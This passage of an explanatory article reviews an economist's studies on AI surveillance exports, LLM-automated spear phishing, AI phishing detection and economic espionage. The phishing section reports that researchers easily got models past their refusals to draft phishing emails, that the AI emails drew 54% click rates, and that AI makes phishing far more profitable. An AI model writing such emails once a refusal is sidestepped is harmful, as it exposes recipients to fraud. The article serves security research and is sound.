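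The team also counted how many of these countries became consolidated democracies. Of the 21 that had imported an above-median amount of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, only one did, compared with five of the 23 that had imported less. The authors admit that the sample is small. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.19, which is not significant even at the 10 per cent level. Countries already moving towards democracy may also have been less interested in buying surveillance systems.

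Feldstein, whose bibliography the team started from, has since argued in *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) that AI has become a crucial tool of repression but also helps activists organise and makes it harder for autocrats to hide corruption. The trade data cover only the government side and don't measure these other effects.

### Regulating the trade

The policy proposals have changed less than the rest of the study. In the 2022 summary, Beraja and colleagues urged governments to treat AI trade like trade in weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and to agree on international standards. From 2023 they used a broader category, products with "global externalities", meaning harm to people outside the sale. Brookings' summary of *Exporting the surveillance state via trade in AI* includes this proposal. The four authors also wrote a 2023 VoxDev column about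 the study for readers interested in development, "How the surveillance state is exported through trade in AI".

The 2025 draft compares surveillance AI with goods made by child labour, because firms may have trained it on data that a state collected for repression. It also compares the technology with pollution, because the buyer may use it to take away other people's rights. It adds that rules would need careful design and a credible commitment from countries to enforce them.

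This last condition is hard to meet. According to the paper, regimes that want more control can buy from different exporters, so a ban by one country might only send its customers elsewhere. An effective agreement would probably need to include China, whose government has made leadership in AI a national goal, and the many other countries that export the technology.

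## Automated phishing and economic espionage, 2024 to 2026

Kao's work with Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman is mostly about the use of AI by police forces and governments, while his phishing research, first circulated with a different team in November 2024, is about its use by criminals. Bulk phishing is cheap but easy to recognise. Spear phishing works better but takes time, because the attacker has to research each target and write a tailored message. A language model can do both the research and the writing, and the team wanted to know how well and at what cost.

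### The team and its earlier experiment

Fred Heiding, a researcher at the Harvard Kennedy School, managed the project. Schneier is at the same school, and Simon Lermen is an independent researcher. Arun Vishwanath, of the Avant Research Group in Buffalo, had developed the V-Triad, a set of rules for writing phishing emails that exploit people's mental shortcuts. These four and Kao wrote the preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). Claudio Mayrink Verdun, of Harvard's engineering school, joined them for the journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, published in *Expert Systems with Applications* in February 2026.

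According to the journal's contribution statement, Kao worked on the methodology, investigation and writing. Heiding, Lermen and Mayrink Verdun also worked on the software. The statement does not specify who did the economic analysis, the part closest to Kao's training.

Before Kao joined them, Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath ran a similar test with Jeremy Bernstein and Peter Park of MIT, circulated as *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) and later revised as *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024). They sent emails to 112 recruits and measured the click-through rate, the share of recipients who click the link. In 2023, GPT-4 on its own did much worse than the experts. The click-through rate was 19 to 28 per cent for generic phishing, 30 to 44 per cent for emails by GPT-4, 69 to 79 per cent for emails that experts wrote with the V-Triad, and 43 to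 81 per cent for emails that GPT-4 wrote with the V-Triad.

### What 101 people clicked on

For the new study, the team built a tool that searches the public web for information about a person, writes a profile and drafts an email based on it. The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o for the research and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the emails. Most models refused when asked openly for phishing emails, but the researchers got round this with little effort. No model refused to research a target. The researchers argue that stricter refusals would also block honest users, because a good phishing email differs from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions. They have not released the code or the final prompt.

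The profiles were accurate and useful in 88 per cent of cases. In another 8 per cent the tool found the right person but little information, and in 4 per cent it described somebody else. Real attackers might get worse results, because the participants had told the researchers their university and field of work, which made them easier to find.

The team recruited participants through flyers and email lists at universities and offered each a $5 gift card or donation. Participants agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails" based on what they had told the researchers. They did not know that the emails would imitate phishing or that the team would record their clicks. The university's ethics board approved this deception. Every link led to a harmless survey, and the researchers explained everything afterwards.

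The researchers randomly assigned the participants to four groups. The control group received an adapted spam email about a research workshop. The second group received an email the researchers wrote using the V-Triad and other persuasion techniques. The third received emails that the tool wrote and sent on its own. The fourth received emails from the tool that two of the researchers could correct. They changed the text of 48 per cent of these emails, usually by a few words, and the profiles on which 8 per cent were based.

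| Emails | People | Clicked | Click-through rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 26 | 3 | 12% | 4–29% |
| Human experts | 24 | 13 | 54% | 35–72% |
| AI alone | 26 | 14 | 54% | 35–71% |
| AI with human help | 25 | 14 | 56% | 37–73% |

The article swaps the sizes of the two AI groups in one passage, but only the sizes shown here match its percentages. The intervals, like the article's error bars, use the Wilson method. AI alone and AI with human help each drew 14 clicks, so their click rates differ by two points only because one group had one fewer person.

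The AI emails clearly did better than the control, by 42 percentage points, though the true figure plausibly lies anywhere between about 20 and 65. The comparison with human experts is much less certain, because the data are compatible with AI being 28 points worse or 27 points better. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect big differences, and failing to find one is weak evidence that the two methods are equally good. Heiding and colleagues write that the AI emails performed "on par" with the experts' emails. That is true of these 101 people, but the study doesn't establish it more generally.

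The expert group is also an awkward benchmark. The experts wrote one email about an interdisciplinary research project and sent it to everyone in their group, while the AI wrote to each person individually. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link mistakenly extended over 25 extra words. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 (38 per cent) who got the email as intended. That difference could easily be chance, but the experts' overall click rate of 54 per cent depends partly on the error. That rate is also well below the 69 to 79 per cent for expert emails in 2023, so AI matched the experts partly because their click rate fell.

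The evidence that the AI's writing improved is stronger. The researchers judged that 71 per cent of the fully automated emails needed no changes, compared with 25 per cent of the AI emails in 2023. However, they were grading their own tool's output, without independent judges.

Clicking a link does not show that a person would have gone on to enter a password or send money. The participants were also expecting emails based on their background, which may have made them less suspicious. The researchers dropped control emails that spam filters had blocked in testing, so the click rate for the control emails describes only spam that reaches an inbox.

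Other researchers have avoided deceiving people. In the user study for *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated how suspicious they found AI-written and real phishing emails. For *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), participants knew the messages were simulated and said whether they would open the link. These designs raise fewer ethical problems, but people may not act as they say they would. Kao and his coauthors observed what people did, which is the main strength of their small experiment.

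### The economics of phishing

The economic analysis treats phishing as a job that competes with other work. In words, the calculation is:

profit per hour = emails per hour × (payoff × click-through rate × conversion rate − running cost) − hourly wage

The conversion rate is the share of clicks that bring in money, and the wage is what the attacker could earn elsewhere. Heiding and colleagues take the payoff, $136, from industry estimates. They found no credible conversion rates for phishing, so they borrowed three from legitimate marketing: 0.6, 2.35 and 7.9 per cent. For wages, they use the US average of $34.55 an hour and a global average of $2.25.

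At the middle conversion rate, each fully automated email brings in an average of about $1.72 ($136 × 0.538 × 0.0235) and costs five cents to produce and send. An attacker who spends a minute on each email earns about $100 an hour, or $98 after subtracting the global wage. Human experts, who spend 30 minutes on each email, earn $1.20 an hour after the same subtraction. If the US wage is subtracted instead, the attacker using AI still earns $66 an hour, while the experts would earn $31 an hour more in an ordinary job.

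The team claims that AI raises profits by up to 50 times but does not show how it reached that number. Experts make a profit in only two of the six combinations of wage and conversion rate. In those two, AI earns about 36 and 82 times as much per hour, so 50 is at least the right order of magnitude. Most of the gain comes from speed, since the AI's profit per person targeted is only about 2.7 times the experts' ($1.63 against $0.60) at the middle conversion rate and the global wage.

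The 30-minute figure is questionable because the model combines the click-through rate of one method with the time required for another. Thirty minutes corresponds to researching and writing to one person, but the experts in the experiment sent a single text to their whole group. If half an hour's work is spread over 24 recipients, the same formula gives the experts about $80 an hour, close to the AI's $98. The authors point out that one text would not suit a larger and more varied group. That is reasonable, but an individually researched email might not get a click-through rate of exactly 54 per cent either.

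The authors estimate that building the tool costs another $16,120, for 260 hours of work at $62 an hour. At the global wage, an attacker would need about 2,800 targets to recover this at the high conversion rate, 9,900 at the middle one and 46,000 at the low one. They also write that AI becomes more profitable than human experts for groups of about 5,000, whatever the conversion rate. Their own inputs suggest a higher threshold at the global wage, where AI saves about $1.05 per email and it would take more than 15,000 emails to pay for the tool. At US wages, fewer than 1,000 would be enough.

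The authors acknowledge that they leave out the time needed to turn a click into money, which makes phishing look more profitable than it is. They also acknowledge that people may learn to defend themselves. The general conclusion is still believable. If a tailored email costs a few cents and takes a minute of work, attackers can profitably target people who were not worth the trouble before. The figure of 50 depends too much on the assumptions to be used as a forecast.

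### Using AI to catch phishing

The researchers also asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate how suspicious each of 381 emails was, and counted any score of at least 50 out of 100 as a detection. Claude caught 97.25 per cent of the 363 phishing emails and flagged none of the 18 legitimate ones. The ten it missed were all among 53 ordinary phishing emails, most of which came from public archives. It caught every AI-written email, while GPT-4o caught only 15 per cent of those the team had sent to participants.

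Claude's result is impressive but is weak evidence of how it would perform on an ordinary inbox. The team's own tool had produced 301 of the phishing emails from similar instructions, so they probably had much in common. Eighteen legitimate emails are also too few to measure false alarms. A filter that wrongly flagged 15 per cent of genuine mail would have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 18. The authors cite an estimate that phishing makes up roughly 1 per cent of all email, and at that rate even a low false-alarm rate could produce more false alarms than real detections.

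Heiding and colleagues estimate that screening 1,000 emails with newer models costs between $3 and $9. If few clicks lead to losses, screening pays for itself once 0.7 to 2.6 per cent of emails are phishing, depending on the model. If many clicks do, a rate below 0.2 per cent is enough. In the preprint, they had concluded that language models help attackers far more than defenders. Their conclusion in the journal version is more balanced. They expect attackers to have an advantage in the near term because companies are slow to adopt new defences, but they consider the defensive technology ready to use.

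### Larger and newer studies

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, are now several generations old. The best newer evidence on people's behaviour is *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, which Czybik, Kouam and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026. They work at the Berlin AI institute BIFOLD, TU Berlin, the French institute Inria and Ruhr University Bochum. Their field experiment compared generic and personalised emails written by people and by AI. It had 7,741 participants, more than 70 times as many as the study by Kao's team.

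BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing* found that personalised AI emails got 2.4 times as many clicks as generic phishing, which its headline rounds up to three. In the Harvard-led study, the ratio was about 4.7. The two ratios are not directly comparable because the generic emails and the participants differed, but the lower one is the safer guide because it comes from a larger sample. The cost was about three cents per email, close to the four cents Kao's team had paid for its AI models.

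Emails written by people had the highest success rates in the German and French study, which is evidence that AI had not yet caught up. But the team used only simple models that it could run on its own computers, and the participants had received security training and knew that they were in a study. BIFOLD expects stronger models and less prepared targets to produce higher click-through rates, which is likely, though the experiment did not test it.

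### The cost of stolen secrets

The profit model leaves out espionage by states, which usually seek information instead of money. Kao has studied the damage from such theft in a separate project with Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (2026), they collected 164 publicly known attempts to steal business secrets from American firms, using court records, government announcements, news reports and other researchers' lists. Most of the cases date from 1995 to 2024. Of the 164 attempts, 126 succeeded and 129 involved China.

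Many of these thefts needed no hacking. A manager at Orbit Irrigation, which makes sprinklers, gave the company's pricing strategy to a Chinese competitor. A technical director at the paint company Valspar copied trade secrets before leaving for a rival in Shanghai, but was arrested before handing them over. Kao and Tadepalli count that case as unsuccessful.

They use an event study to compare each victim with other firms in the same narrow industry. Five years after a successful theft began, victims' revenue was about 40 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. Spending on research and development (R&D) fell by a similar amount, but more gradually, and that estimate is less certain. Averaged over all the years after the theft, the estimated fall was about 24 per cent for revenue and 16 per cent for R&D, though the R&D figure is not statistically significant.

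Thieves might choose firms that were about to decline anyway. The 38 failed attempts help to test this, because thieves also chose those firms but stole nothing from them. The revenue of these firms hardly changed. Kao and Tadepalli report a p-value of 0.0028 for the difference between the two groups, far below the usual 5 per cent threshold. That is hard to reconcile with their standard errors of 0.081 and 0.116, which would imply a p-value of about 0.11 if the two estimates were independent. The comparison still supports the view that theft reduces revenue, but perhaps less strongly than the reported p-value implies.

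Firms with poor security could also be easier to rob and worse run. The authors acknowledge this, and find no significant differences between the two groups before the attempts. They also find that the revenue losses occurred entirely among victims who had claimed above-median damages, as one would expect if theft caused the losses. A larger limitation is that they can study only thefts that were discovered and made public.

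### From 60 per cent to 40 per cent

Kao and Tadepalli also examined whether theft harms whole industries. In their December 2025 draft, they estimated that American exports in a targeted sector were 60 per cent lower ten years later (Kao and Tadepalli, 2025). Marginal Revolution's *The economics of corporate espionage* (2026) circulated that figure in February. They lowered the estimate to 40 per cent in their March 2026 draft, and Kao now gives that figure on his website.

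The authors have not explained the change. Both drafts compare targeted product categories with similar untargeted ones, and both use the 129 cases that involved China. The March draft defines the timing of each theft more precisely in the equation for firms, but this may only be clearer notation. The authors may have corrected the data or the code, but neither draft mentions a correction. The export estimate shifted by 20 points with no visible change in method, which is a good reason to treat it as provisional.

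Even a 40 per cent loss is large for a whole sector. The authors call the effects "surprisingly large" and suggest that this is because victims are often industry leaders and thieves return to the same sectors. They found no fall in American exports after failed theft attempts, which supports their interpretation, though successful thefts had also occurred in a third of the product categories in that test.

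China's gains are less clear. Its exports in the targeted sectors fell at first and then recovered, while world exports fell by about 10 per cent, so the authors interpret the result as a net loss and not just a transfer from the United States to China. But Chinese exports also rose in sectors where the theft had failed, so it is difficult to say what would have happened without the theft. Chinese firms may also have used stolen technology to sell more at home, which would not appear in export data.

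### How the victims responded

Kao and Tadepalli found little sign that firms became more guarded after losing valuable secrets. Victims were less likely to patent, but they filed at least as many patents per dollar of R&D and were no less likely to work with inventors in China. They did not leave the Chinese market. Relative to revenue, they hired as many Chinese science and engineering graduates on student work permits as before. Kao and Tadepalli combined five such measures into an index of openness and could rule out a fall of more than 0.04 standard deviations.

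One result fits less well. Five years after a theft, the number of Asian scientists at victim firms had fallen by 50 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for other scientists. The difference is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Employees' reviews of their firms' inclusiveness did not get worse, so the authors think Asian scientists probably had better offers elsewhere. The reviews are fairly weak evidence. The authors accept that a firm could quietly stop making offers to Asian scientists without its existing staff noticing. They also had to estimate the inclusiveness ratings before 2020 from the text of the reviews.

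They also searched the transcripts of companies' calls with investors for changes in more than 16,000 features of language. Only two changed significantly, and both were matters of style. In their view, firms seem to "bury their heads in the sand", perhaps to reassure shareholders, to protect the managers responsible or because they overestimate their lead. Firms may instead have tightened internal controls, such as limits on who can open which files, but the data do not cover such controls. The authors consider this explanation unlikely, but tighter controls would be an obvious response to theft by an employee, and a firm could introduce them without patenting less or hiring differently.

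They warn against using their results to justify weaker standards of evidence in espionage cases and cite research showing that prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 have been biased against ethnically Chinese defendants.

Kao has also studied the US Congress with Sara Ji. They found that personal staff help moderate ideological extremism within each party, while representatives account for most of the polarisation. They also found that staff are more productive when they work for effective representatives, and that managers contribute less than other kinds of staff.
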